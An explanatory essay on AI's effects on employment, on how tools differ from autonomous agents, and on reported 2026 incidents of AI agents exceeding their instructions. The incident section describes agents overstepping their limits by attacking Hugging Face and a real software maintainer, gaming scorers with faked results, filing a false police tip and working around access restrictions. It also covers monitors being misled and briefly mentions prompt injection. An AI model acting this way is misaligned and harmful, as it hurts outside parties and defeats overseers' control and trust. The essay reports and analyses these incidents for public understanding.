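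McCrory did find that companies were hiring fewer young people for the jobs most exposed to AI. A November report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by a former commerce secretary, examines this kind of loss. It estimates that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than if employment had continued on its 2005–2019 path, a shortfall of about 4.5 per cent. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, quote the report's explanation that the missing workers are "not being hired in the first place".

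The two findings are compatible. A comparison of unemployment between occupations can miss graduates who never get a first job as an analyst, because the statistics don't count them as unemployed analysts. But the report's figure depends on the assumption that the old trend would otherwise have continued. Its researchers caution that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may account for some of the gap.

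*Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a working paper from the US Census Bureau, found that employment soon after graduation fell by five percentage points among graduates whose degrees were most exposed to AI, and their earnings fell by 13 per cent. Part of the drop in earnings came from graduates taking jobs in lower-paying sectors. Most of these graduates did find work, which resembles the recovery that economists describe, but the work paid less.

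AI could also reduce pay without reducing employment. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a paper from the investment firm Apollo, compared 321 occupations between 2015 and 2025. After 2023, real wage growth in occupations where people used Claude heavily fell by 6.7 per cent relative to the others, with no detectable effect on employment. The fall was largest among the lowest earners, which seems odd for a technology that mostly does office work. Unusual movements in low-paid workers' wages after the pandemic may have distorted the result.

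Freelancers are easier to study because they compete for each contract. Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of the University of California, Los Angeles, analysed about 2.3 million Upwork contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) reports that demand fell by about 7 per cent in the kinds of work most exposed to language models. Price became a better predictor of who would be hired, while education, experience and client ratings became worse ones. Clients may have decided that a cheaper freelancer with AI was good enough, so AI can reduce the value of expertise even while people keep the work.

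AI also creates demand on the same marketplace. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more hours. Both companies have an interest in this conclusion, but it is plausible because new technologies usually bring new tasks. The study doesn't show that the freelancers who lost work are getting the new projects.

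The consultancy McKinsey expects this mismatch to be common. *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026) projects that the American economy could create more jobs over the next decade than automation replaces, but that about 11 million workers may have to change occupation. Only about one in seven of them could do so with little or no retraining, and roughly 85 per cent of the growing jobs require some kind of credential. Anthropic has also published scenarios. *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs* (Jassem, 2026) describes three levels of disruption to the American job market, including the loss of one in five white-collar jobs within four years.

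The evidence from 2026 suggests that AI has made it harder to start some white-collar careers and may have held down some wages, but it has not caused mass unemployment. The 1/(1 − *s*) arithmetic implies this result while people still do an essential part of nearly every job, so the evidence can't show whether the recovery would survive AI that does everything. Most of the data also describe workers' experience with weaker models than those available in December 2026.

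### Building AI that needs people

The argument so far has mostly been about how workers will cope with AI, with its direction taken as fixed. Gabriel Unger, an economist at Stanford, and Arvind Narayanan, one of the forecasters who expect AI to spread gradually, think companies and researchers can change that direction. In *Steering AI Beyond Automation* (2026), they accept that automation is sometimes good but argue that too much research is meant to replace people and too little is meant to make them more capable.

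Unger and Narayanan propose "white box" agents, which would show their sources, assumptions, methods and doubts as they worked, so that a person could step in partway through. Without open-source software, they suggest, coding agents could have learned only from finished programs, and would produce working machine code that no programmer could read or improve. Real coding agents produce source code, which programmers can correct and build on. Unger and Narayanan want the same for law, medicine and science, where records of how experts reach their results are much scarcer. They also want agents to respond quickly enough for real conversation, because an agent that takes twenty minutes to answer each question is more like a contractor than a partner.

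These designs could keep people useful for longer and would make AI's mistakes easier to find. But Unger and Narayanan acknowledge a drawback, which is that companies are already collecting records of how people work in order to automate that work. The same records could be used to train an agent either to collaborate with a lawyer or to replace one.

Amodei said in May that companies can use AI to do the same work with fewer resources or to do more with the ones they have. Doing more makes sense as long as an employee with AI achieves more than AI alone. If AI became better than the employee at every part of the job, including deciding when to ask for help, the employee would slow it down, and a company that kept people would have higher costs than its competitors. Governments could still pay for work that they want people to do. Irwin and Brown report that Gene Sperling, who advised three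 American presidents on economic policy, proposes using the gains from AI to create jobs in caregiving, education and public services. Those jobs would exist because voters had chosen to fund them, even if a machine could do the work more cheaply.

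## Autonomy: tools, automatic machines and agents

Autonomy is the degree to which a system chooses and carries out steps towards a goal without a person directing each one. A machine that can do nearly every task in a job has little autonomy if a person must start each step, as with a calculator. Autonomy matters mainly for the claim that people who use AI stay in control of it. Writers discussed self-operating devices long before engineers could build many of them, and people who disagree today about whether AI is a tool repeat several of those writers' positions.

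### Instruments that do their own work

Aristotle, in *Politics*, divided instruments into lifeless and living ones. A ship's pilot has a lifeless instrument in the rudder and a living one in the look-out man. Aristotle was defending slavery, and he classed the servant as an instrument that "takes precedence of all other instruments". He added that if a shuttle could weave and a plectrum could play the lyre with no hand to guide them, master craftsmen would not need servants and masters would not need slaves. He compared such tools to two examples from myth, the moving statues of the inventor Daedalus and the tripods of the god Hephaestus, which entered the assembly of the gods by themselves.

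Aristotle imagined instruments that worked by "obeying or anticipating the will of others". Obeying and anticipating are different abilities. A power loom obeys in the sense that it runs when somebody starts it. A good servant also anticipates, because few orders mention everything that matters. An AI agent has to do some of this too.

By 1867, when Karl Marx quoted the passage in *Capital Volume One*, steam-powered looms did weave with no hand on the shuttle, but they had not freed the weavers. Marx explained that an expensive machine loses money whenever it stands idle, so its owner wants people to tend it for as many hours as possible.

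Marx also asked what separates a machine from a tool. Engineers of his day called a machine a complex tool, but he thought this definition was no help in understanding history. Others said that a person powers a tool, while an animal, wind or water powers a machine. Marx objected that this rule makes an ox-drawn plough a machine but makes a circular loom a mere tool if a single labourer works it, even though the loom makes 96,000 passes of the thread a minute.

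Marx's own answer was that a machine takes the tool out of the worker's hand and fits it into a mechanism, which then performs the operations the worker used to perform. Hardly anyone could spin two threads at once by hand, but even the earliest spinning jenny had 12 to 18 spindles. A system of machines became automatic when it made every movement needed to process the material and workers only attended to it. Marx wrote that in the factory "the machine makes use of" the worker, who has to keep up with its movements instead of setting his own pace.

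On this account, a power drill is still close to a tool. A motor replaces the strength of the carpenter's arm, but the carpenter holds and guides the drill. A table saw is closer to a machine, because the bench holds the blade and the fence guides the cut.

Lewis Mumford, an American historian of technology, treated the difference between tools and machines as one of degree. In *Technics and Civilization* (1934), he wrote that a machine depends less than a tool on its operator's skill and strength. He associated tools with manipulation and machines with automatic action, and placed lathes and drills in between. The extracts in A History of the Present's *Technics and Civilization* (2016) show that his model of an automatic machine was the clock. He described it as a power-machine whose product is seconds and minutes.

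The essayist Scott Russell Sanders, quoted in John D. Cook's *The difference between machines and tools*, distinguishes tools from machines only by whether the skill is in the user or the device. Sanders spoiled a lot of wood before he could saw a right angle by hand, but any beginner can cut one with a powered mitre box, so he calls the mitre box a machine. By his standard, a calculator is also a machine, since it does long division for people who never learned how. Many of the "tools" that people cite to reassure others about AI therefore already take over some of their users' skill.

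Mumford still did not believe that machines were in charge. *Choice and the Machine* (The Frailest Thing, 2014) quotes him as writing that "the machine itself makes no demands and holds out no promises"; only people do. He thought people overlooked their own choices about technology because they made so many of them in small steps.

Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872) contains both sides of the modern dispute. Its narrator visits a country that abolished every invention of the previous 271 years after a scholar persuaded people that machines were dangerous. The scholar fears how fast machines are changing, not any existing machine, and argues that a servant can become a master by steps too small to notice. He says the miners and stokers who spend their lives feeding steam engines are already the engines' servants. An opponent replies that machines are limbs people keep outside their bodies.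 To him, a spade lengthens the forearm, and a train is a giant foot that five hundred people can own at once.

The idea of the extra limb suits a spade, which moves only when its owner moves it, but it suits an AI agent badly, since the agent may do things its owner has never thought of. But the scholar admits a weakness in his own case. He says that machines are superb within their own narrow work but sometimes go from bad to worse when something disturbs it, and that animals cope better with emergencies.

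The French archaeologist André Leroi-Gourhan later described this history as a series of handovers from people to machines. In *Gesture and Program*, he observed that machines had come to contain the tool and the gesture that once guided it, automatic devices the memory of how an operation goes, and electronic equipment the programming. When he wrote in the 1960s, a person still had to write the program, whereas an AI agent can work out its own sequence of actions from a one-sentence request.

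At the G7 summit in Italy in June 2024, Pope Francis contrasted AI with simple tools such as knives. He said a knife is under its user's control, and whether it does good depends only on that person. AI, he said, can adapt by itself to the task it receives and, if people design it that way, can make choices independently of the user to reach the goal. He still called AI a tool, and he distinguished these choices from decisions, which he thought only human beings could make.

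### Automatic, goal-directed and autonomous

Researchers and companies use the word "agent" in several ways. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, compare OpenAI's definition, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", with Anthropic's, which requires a language model to direct its own process and tool use. They define autonomy as the capacity to operate without external guidance, but a clock has that capacity too. Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025), in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, cite a narrower definition, in which an autonomous system makes its own decisions and learns from its environment, while an automated one follows its design. But learning isn't essential, because an agent can choose its own steps even if its model hasn't changed since training.

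Three definitions are enough to separate most cases:

- A system is automatic if, once somebody has started it, it carries out its operation without a person making each movement.
- It is goal-directed if it compares the current situation with a target and acts to reduce the difference.
- It is autonomous to the extent that it chooses steps towards a goal which neither its designers nor its user laid down.

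| | Automatic | Goal-directed | Autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table saw | Only the spinning blade | No | No |
| Thermostat | Yes | Yes, towards one temperature | No |
| Aircraft autopilot | Yes | Yes, towards a course and altitude | Hardly |
| Trading program | Yes | Yes, towards a profit or a good price | Within its strategy |
| AI agent on a week's project | Yes | Yes, towards a finished project | To a high degree |

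The saw's motor turns the blade, but a person has to push every board. A thermostat works without an operator and has a target temperature. Adewumi and colleagues use it as their example of a "simple reflex agent", which follows fixed rules such as turning the heating on below 20 degrees. If somebody leaves a window open, the heating stays on, because the thermostat has no other response. A thermostat would not meet Lassiter and Bent's higher standard for goal-directed behaviour, which includes forming and understanding objectives. Even so, it acts to keep a room warm without being alive, which makes it a counterexample to Andreessen's argument that AI can't have goals because it isn't alive.

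A simple autopilot works like several thermostats. It measures how far the aircraft has drifted from its heading or altitude and moves the controls to correct the drift. An airliner's autopilot can follow an entire route, but the crew enter that route beforehand.

A trading program has more freedom. It may decide when to buy, how much and at what price, and it does so faster than anyone could approve the orders. In August 2012 faulty software at the American firm Knight Capital sent out millions of unwanted orders and lost the company more than $400 million in about 45 minutes. The program had very little autonomy, since its designers could have listed everything it could do (buy, sell or cancel), but its speed and access to a real market were enough to cause the damage.

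Suppose a company tells an AI agent to move its customer records to a new system by Friday, without listing the steps. The agent examines the old database, writes a program to convert it and runs a test, which finds that three thousand customers appear twice. It may merge the duplicate records, keep both versions or ask somebody. An employee doing the same project would make dozens of such decisions without mentioning most of them.

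Adewumi and colleagues use a three-level scale of autonomy that the systems engineer Bernard Zeigler published in 1990. A system at level 1 achieves objectives that somebody has set, a system at level 2 also adapts to changes in its environment, and a system at level 3 develops objectives of its own. Adewumi and colleagues argue that nobody should build a level 3 system without responsible human oversight. The agent with the customer records is at level 2, because the company set its objective. But it also sets itself smaller objectives, such as getting access to the billing server, so the boundary with level 3 is hard to locate. Adewumi and colleagues also say that even level 2 autonomous weapons would be enough for an existential threat if nobody oversaw them.

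Autonomy also depends on more than the model. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, distinguishes an agent's autonomy from the range of actions it can take and the complexity of the goals it can pursue. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, can ask for permission before it acts, or a user can switch to a mode that skips these requests. The model and its available actions are the same in both modes, but the agent has much more autonomy in the second.

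### What agents add

People leave many more decisions to an agent than to a machine they operate. A carpenter positioning a drill decides where the hole will go. If a manager tells an agent to "move the records by Friday", the agent could do it through thousands of different sequences of actions, including some that the manager would have forbidden if they had come to mind. Chess programs also choose their own moves, but the rules of chess define in advance which moves are legal.

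Agents also work in open environments. Stein contrasts a program that can only transfer a cryptocurrency with one that controls a web browser, where almost anything may turn up. For example, a criminal can plant text in a web page in the hope that an agent will treat it as an order, a trick called prompt injection. A table saw doesn't take instructions from the material it cuts. Self-driving cars and trading programs also cope with unpredictable surroundings, but they can take only a few kinds of action.

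Agents continue when something blocks them, which may be the change that has attracted the least notice. Marx admired a recent improvement to the power loom, a device that stopped it as soon as the bobbin in the shuttle ran out of thread. Another device stopped a spinning mill's drawing frame whenever a strand of fibre broke. These machines stopped so that a worker could deal with the problem. When an agent's action fails, the error message goes back into the model's input, and the model proposes something else. This gives the agent some of the provision for emergencies that Butler's scholar thought machines lacked, and it is a large part of why anyone would trust an agent with a week's work.

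An obstacle to an agent's task may be deliberate. When an agent can't open a folder, the cause may be a network fault or a restriction the company imposed, and the two can produce much the same error message. In 2026 several agents worked around restrictions that people had meant them to obey.

It can also be dangerous for an automatic machine to stop when nobody is ready to take over. In 2009 ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected, as designed. The pilots, suddenly flying by hand at night, stalled the aircraft, and all 228 people on board died.

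Each of these abilities has a precedent. Satellite navigation chooses a route and finds another when the driver misses a turn, and a robot vacuum cleaner tries a new direction when it hits a chair leg. Earlier machines did not combine all of these abilities in one system that can do many kinds of work.

A carpenter controls a drill by directing it and by being able to stop it. Someone who gives an agent a week's project no longer directs each step, and in that respect the agent differs in kind from the drill. The user may still be able to stop the agent, and can limit its permissions or inspect its work from time to time. An employer has roughly the same means of controlling an employee, and people have run large organisations that way for centuries. But employers also rely on employees working at human speed, fearing the loss of their jobs and usually knowing which unstated rules apply.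 An agent works much faster, has no career to lose, and may not recognise those rules.

### What 177,000 agent tools do

Like Aristotle's servant, an AI agent is an instrument that uses other instruments. In software, an "agent tool" is a function that an agent can call, for example to search the web or send an email. Stein, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, studied 177,436 such tools to learn what agents can do.

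Developers publish many of these functions through the Model Context Protocol, a standard introduced in November 2024 for connecting AI models to other software. A program called a server offers one or more tools to any agent that connects to it. Stein searched two large public collections, found 73,338 possible servers and narrowed them to 19,388 whose tools he could identify. He then had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, sort the tools into three classes. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the agent, such as a file or a bank balance. As a check, fourteen people with advanced degrees in machine learning each labelled 100 tools, and they agreed with the model 81 per cent of the time.

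| Class of agent tool | Share of tools published | Share of downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 50.6% | 31.7% |
| Reasoning | 13.4% | 3.3% |
| Action | 36.0% | 64.8% |

Most published tools only read or analyse, but developers far more often download the ones that act. Between November 2024 and February 2026, the share of downloads going to tools that act rose from 27 to 65 per cent overall, and from 21 to 71 per cent among tools from registered companies. Stein attributes most of the shift to general-purpose tools that let an agent operate a web browser or a whole computer.

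The download figures are more reliable for the direction of change than for exact percentages. They cover only 3,854 of the servers, and they record installations, not what agents did afterwards. Stein also had to assume that each installation of a server meant one use of every tool on it, so a server with twenty action tools counts for much more than an equally popular one with two. He cautions that the data may mostly reflect what developers are trying out, not what businesses use every day.

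"Action" also covers much ordinary work. About 67 per cent of the tools, and 90 per cent of server downloads, are for software development and other computing tasks, and most action tools serve occupations with medium stakes. In riskier fields, they tend to handle the less risky parts of the job. Medical tools, for example, process images but do not authorise prescriptions. Finance is an exception, as the number of servers with tools that can make payments grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

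The study measures what agents can do, but it can't show how often they do it unsupervised. An agent that edits a file after its user clicks "approve" is using an action tool with very little autonomy. Stein cites a survey in which 68 per cent of those who deploy agents typically allowed them no more than ten steps before a person intervened. An agent with a week's project would need far more than ten. In early 2026, many organisations seem to have agents that can act but aren't yet allowed to act alone for long.

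### Could AI have stayed a tool?

In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that people could get most of the benefits of advanced AI without building agents. He was criticising the Singularity Institute, a small nonprofit that feared a very capable AI would harm humanity in pursuing its goals. His example was Google Maps, which plans a route better than he could but leaves the driving to him. In his account, a tool and an agent both begin by calculating which action would best achieve some aim. An agent then carries out the action, while a tool shows it to the user with its likely effects and some alternatives.

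Karnofsky wrote that every software application he knew of worked like a tool, including Google Search and Siri. Trading programs were already an exception, and Knight Capital's losses came less than three months later. But he was broadly right that tools would come first. The chatbots of 2022 and 2023 returned text, and a person decided what to do with it. He underestimated how easily people could let the software act on its own output, and programmers soon turned the same kind of model into agents. His proposal is still feasible, since anyone can give an agent only perception and reasoning tools, but users have to want that restriction. The proposal also limits only autonomy. The physicist Anthony Aguirre has since proposed a version of Tool AI that limits generality and capability as well.

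Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, replied in June 2012 that Google Maps was a misleading example. It searches a road network for the fastest route, and everyone knows what "fastest" means. A system that planned something more complicated would consider actions with more consequences than anyone could read about. To write a usable summary, it would have to pick out the ones people care about, so its designers would still face much of the problem that Karnofsky hoped to avoid. For example, if the system proposed an irrigation scheme and its summary left out that a town downstream would lose its water, the farmers who approved the scheme would formally be in charge but wouldn't know about the harm to the town.

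Language models have weakened part of this objection. Their training text includes many discussions of what people worry about, so a model asked about irrigation could well mention the town without being told to. The limits of human review remain a serious problem. A programmer may approve a thousand lines of code after reading a one-paragraph summary, and Stein expects reviewing to become arduous as general-purpose tools spread. He also notes that an agent with only reasoning tools can still deceive its user, although it can't act by itself.

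The independent writer Gwern Branwen argued in 2016 that Tool AI would be unstable even if it were safe, because agents would be worth more. If two firms have equally good trading software and one waits for a person to confirm each order, the other will trade first. Branwen added that agents can become more intelligent than tools, because a system that chooses what to examine, compute or try next can learn more from the same effort.

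Of all these predictions, Branwen's has held up best. The action share of downloads more than doubled in sixteen months and rose fastest among tools from registered companies, which have the clearest commercial motives. The training behind "reasoning" models also resembles the learning Branwen described. But the firms that stop their agents after ten steps are responding to economic pressure too. When an agent's mistake would cost more than an employee's time, a cautious firm has good reason to pay for supervision. The pressure towards autonomy should therefore increase as agents become more reliable, but in some kinds of work it may stay weak for years.

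In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a 2019 report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, questioned whether advanced AI would take the form of a single powerful agent. He argued that companies develop AI to provide services, such as translating a document or designing a part, and that each service has a bounded task, a limited budget and a deadline. As AI took over more of the work of AI research, it would produce new services faster, including services that develop other services. People could then have AI for every task without a single system pursuing long-term goals across all of them.

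Some of this has happened. About 86 per cent of the tools in Stein's collection work only in constrained environments, such as a single company's database. AI also helps to build them, and the share of new servers that show signs of AI assistance rose from 6 per cent in January 2025 to 62 per cent in February 2026. But Drexler's services have mostly become tools for general models, which select which ones to call and in what order. Tools that give agents a browser or a whole computer make up only 14 per cent of the total but nearly half of downloads.

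A company can still use Drexler's design by giving each agent one job, a few permissions and a time limit. The design is easier to enforce with narrow tools, because a function that only transfers cryptocurrency has an obvious risk, whereas a browser can download a necessary file or a virus. Stein suggests that developers and regulators could require a person to authenticate each consequential action, such as a large transfer or a legal registration. The user would then control those steps much as a carpenter controls a drill, and the agent would choose the rest.

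## AI agents that exceeded their instructions in 2026

In 2026, AI developers and a British government laboratory reported that their agents had acted against people and organisations outside their assigned tasks. Most of these agents were taking cybersecurity tests, in which an agent must find and exploit a weakness in a practice system, often to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. Each test has a set task and leaves a record of the agent's actions, so investigators can compare the two.

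### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 8 July OpenAI started a test called ExploitGym with tens of thousands of agents. Each was supposed to work alone and break into one piece of practice software through a particular weakness. The test's designers had accidentally made some tasks impossible.

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating what the agents did next. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how agents, usually those with impossible tasks, looked for ways to cheat and came across one another. About 1,200 agents joined an unauthorised message board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files. One agent became a chief organiser and, while it was active, sent about a tenth of the work assignments on the board.

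Within hours the agents could produce the correct flag for any task. They held it back because they expected the scoring program to read the record of their work and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. On 11 July about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mainly to learn how the scoring program worked. They ran their own commands on its servers before Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never set up the check that the agents were trying to defeat, so the flags they already had would have passed.

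Nobody at OpenAI chose Hugging Face as a target or asked the agents to cooperate. The agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task. Yet when the attack began, more than 90 per cent of the 533 agents already established on the board quickly joined in.

METR's figures are approximate. The researchers relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to read about 1,300 very long transcripts. They could not run the main model involved, and their agreement with OpenAI did not cover the extent of the damage to Hugging Face.

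When a table saw kicks back, it throws the board at the operator and spoils the cut, so the saw is failing at its task when it endangers someone. The agents were making skilled progress towards a passing score, but by a route that nobody had chosen. Their problem is harder to fix. A riving knife reduces kickback without making the saw worse at cutting, whereas the persistence that led the agents to exceed their instructions also makes them useful.

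The attack also spread, unlike a saw accident. One agent found a way in, another posted a copy of the method, and hundreds then used it.

### A British test that reached real people

From 25 to 28 July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested several models on cybersecurity challenges. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the company's model Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a flag from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off safeguards against cyberattacks. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, AISI acknowledged that nobody had explicitly told the agents what they were not allowed to do online.

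AISI's *Incident Report* found unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Nine of those 10 were among Mythos 5's 43 runs. In the worst, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project, created several fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it, and tried to trick other AI coding assistants. AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and contained the activity within about an hour. According to a passage Willison quotes from AISI's technical paper, the attempts had failed and AISI knew of no real-world harm.

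AISI turned off the safeguards, much as a carpenter might remove a saw's guard. The danger of an unguarded saw is familiar and comes from a known place, the blade, whereas Mythos 5 invented several people to put pressure on a stranger. The security expert Bruce Schneier calls such conduct "genie behavior" (Schneier, 2026, *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*). In folklore, a genie often grants a wish by means the wisher would have refused.

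Mythos 5's reasoning described the people it attacked as "personas", as though they were part of the exercise. If this was an honest mistake, better information should have stopped the attack. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by replaying the run in a simulation without internet access. During a long job, an agent periodically summarises its earlier work and continues from the summary. The researchers added evidence to this summary that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. Then they either let the model resume its task or asked it directly about the situation.

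After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. Yet when it resumed the task, it attacked in every observed run, even after 16 additions. The researchers then added a section telling it not to attack, and it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. An explicit order therefore worked much better than evidence, but was far less reliable than a drill's trigger.

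Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning", meaning reasoning that wrongly concludes that the model's current approach is acceptable. For example, Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. Human programmers use such assistants too, so the file was not evidence either way. Every clearly invalid argument the researchers found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated.

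To find out whether other models behaved similarly, they ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the test.

| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason in its reasoning for not going ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or out of scope |
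| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or out of scope |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

A low rate doesn't always mean restraint. GPT-5.5 never attempted a delivery, but mostly because something blocked it. The newer Claude models did much better than Mythos 5, but they also said far more often that they might be in an alignment test, which may be why they behaved well. GPT-6 Astra's result could be misleading in the other direction, because in 89 per cent of its runs it said the results it was receiving were fabricated, and it might have acted differently on the real internet.

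### A false murder tip and twenty visa forms

Anthropic described a milder group of cases in October. It had asked a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to invent example tasks for random web pages and carry them out. The instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but they did not prohibit using forms. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that one page about an unsolved murder had a police tip form. On 18 July the model filled in the form, writing that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description", although the page gave no description. The tip was marked as spam on arrival and never reached investigators.

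Stan's *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (2026) reports that other agents filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a US State Department form, and that the department processed none of them. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that Claude also exploited basic software flaws to run commands on servers and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access code. Anthropic judged that these cases had minimal real-world impact and turned off live internet access for its internal tests.

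The police tip is the closest of these incidents to an ordinary accident with a power tool. A saw that cuts someone's hand is doing what it always does, but in the wrong place. Haiku did roughly what its instructions asked, on a page where nobody would have wanted it to. A rule against submitting forms might have prevented this, but an employer doesn't need a rule against inventing a witness in a murder case, because employees already know not to. The cases in which Claude worked around a fee are less like accidents, because the restriction itself showed that someone wanted to keep users out.

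### Tests and ordinary use

These incidents are a poor guide to how often agents misbehave in ordinary work, because the cybersecurity tests involve conditions that an accountant's agent, for example, does not face. Testers instruct a model to break into something, run it for hours, and often turn off the safeguards that customers' versions have.

In September Anthropic assessed four other incidents in which Claude gained unauthorised access to real systems. The instructions for each test said there was no internet connection, but a configuration error had left one open. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely when nobody has told Claude to carry out a cyberattack. It found that the safeguards on one of its released models would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. It also searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. Most of those transcripts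 showed no sign of internet access and so gave Claude no opportunity to misbehave in this way, which means that four in 481 million is not a reliable estimate of how often it would do so.

These four incidents caused limited harm. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company whose name resembled that of its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 systems installed, then used a password or similar credential from one of them to enter a security firm's database. No published account from 2026 reports any physical injuries.

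The incidents also don't show an AI system pursuing a long-term aim of its own. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so to get a passing score. At least 96 transcripts contain results that agents had faked, but these were small trials. In the cases METR examined, the agents' reasoning about faking results concerned deceiving the automated scorer, never people.

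The incidents do provide evidence about control, because a user can stop an agent only after noticing that something is wrong. A carpenter would notice a saw cutting the wrong board immediately, but nobody at Anthropic spotted the false police tip for about two months. AISI stopped its agents within about an hour of discovering the problem, though the test had been running since 25 July.

### Faulty models or careless companies

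People disagree about what caused these incidents. Many AI safety researchers see them as failures of alignment, which AISI (2026) defines as whether a model reliably acts as intended, including respecting the limits people set. On this view, similar incidents will do more damage as models become more capable, and will be harder to detect if models learn to hide their reasoning.

Anthropic at first resisted this view, then moved towards it. In July it called three of its incidents closer to operational failures, because Claude's reasoning kept referring to the internet as a simulation. It withdrew that explanation in September, after its researchers had shown separate copies of Mythos 5 individual results from the incident without the surrounding task. These copies were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real, so the evidence was clear enough for the model to interpret correctly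 when it had no task to finish. Anthropic concluded that its models had reasoned in a biased way and been reckless.

Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the test allowed the attack. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often. Its failure looks more like a misunderstanding that clearer instructions could prevent, while Mythos 5 continued despite evidence that should have stopped it.

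Cybersecurity specialists mostly blame the companies for neglecting basic precautions. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) states that OpenAI ran its test with "insufficient safeguards". The details support the specialists, since OpenAI failed to keep its agents apart, AISI gave internet access to agents without safeguards, and Anthropic left open a connection that it had told its models did not exist. Anthropic believes its own incidents would not have happened if it had isolated the tests properly.

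Both explanations can be true, because one covers why the models attacked and the other covers why their attacks could reach anyone. Isolation would have protected Hugging Face whatever was wrong with the models, so the specialists are right about how to run a test safely. But isolation is much less useful once agents are used for real work. An agent that pays invoices needs access to a bank account, so its owner has to rely partly on how it behaves with that access.

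Even if carelessness explains every incident, agents need different precautions from power tools. A saw's guard keeps the operator's hands away from the blade, but it doesn't have to stop the saw from starting another job. Most of the precautions that OpenAI neglected are ones that stop an agent from starting work it wasn't given.

### Kapoor and Narayanan's middle position

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who expect AI to spread gradually, tried to reconcile the two sides in an essay published on 14 September, *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026). They agree with the security specialists that OpenAI took inadequate precautions, and with safety researchers that new technical and legal measures are urgent. They also argue that companies should be liable for what their agents do.

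Kapoor and Narayanan mainly propose putting additional effort into control rather than alignment. By control they mean security measures for AI agents, such as limiting what they can reach and monitoring what they do. They say that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, but that more capable agents will require better ones. They call for research on control, usable tools based on existing knowledge, and changes inside companies to make sure that staff use those tools. They reject the assumption that an agent outside its owner's control is inherently catastrophic, and would rather strengthen defences against particular dangers, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

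Anthropic's results partly support this proposal. Its new monitors, which can block an agent's actions as they happen, reliably caught the behaviour seen in its incidents. But monitors that review a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's repeated statements that everything was simulated misled the monitors too. Some methods of control therefore depend on the model's reasoning being honest, which is partly a matter of alignment.

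Kapoor and Narayanan also say their original essay paid too little attention to dangers that arise while companies are developing and testing a model, before the public can use it. They say they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also say they gave too little weight to AI's uneven progress across skills, and so underestimated how quickly it could improve at cyberattacks.

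Their first two admissions affect the comparison with earlier tools. If AI spreads slowly through the economy, businesses and governments have time to adapt to each new use. That delay did not protect Hugging Face, because the agents that attacked it were still in a test. Society also cannot count on companies to take obvious precautions, and the history of the table saw suggests the same.

On the other hand, Kapoor and Narayanan think the incidents support their view that AI's dangers develop gradually. People learned about badly behaved agents while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at covering their tracks, and the public reacted fiercely even though the damage was small. This is the most hopeful interpretation of the incidents, and so far the facts mostly fit it. But early warnings help only if somebody sees them, and Anthropic did not find one incident from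 January until August, even though Claude had made no attempt to hide what it had done.

### "Going rogue"

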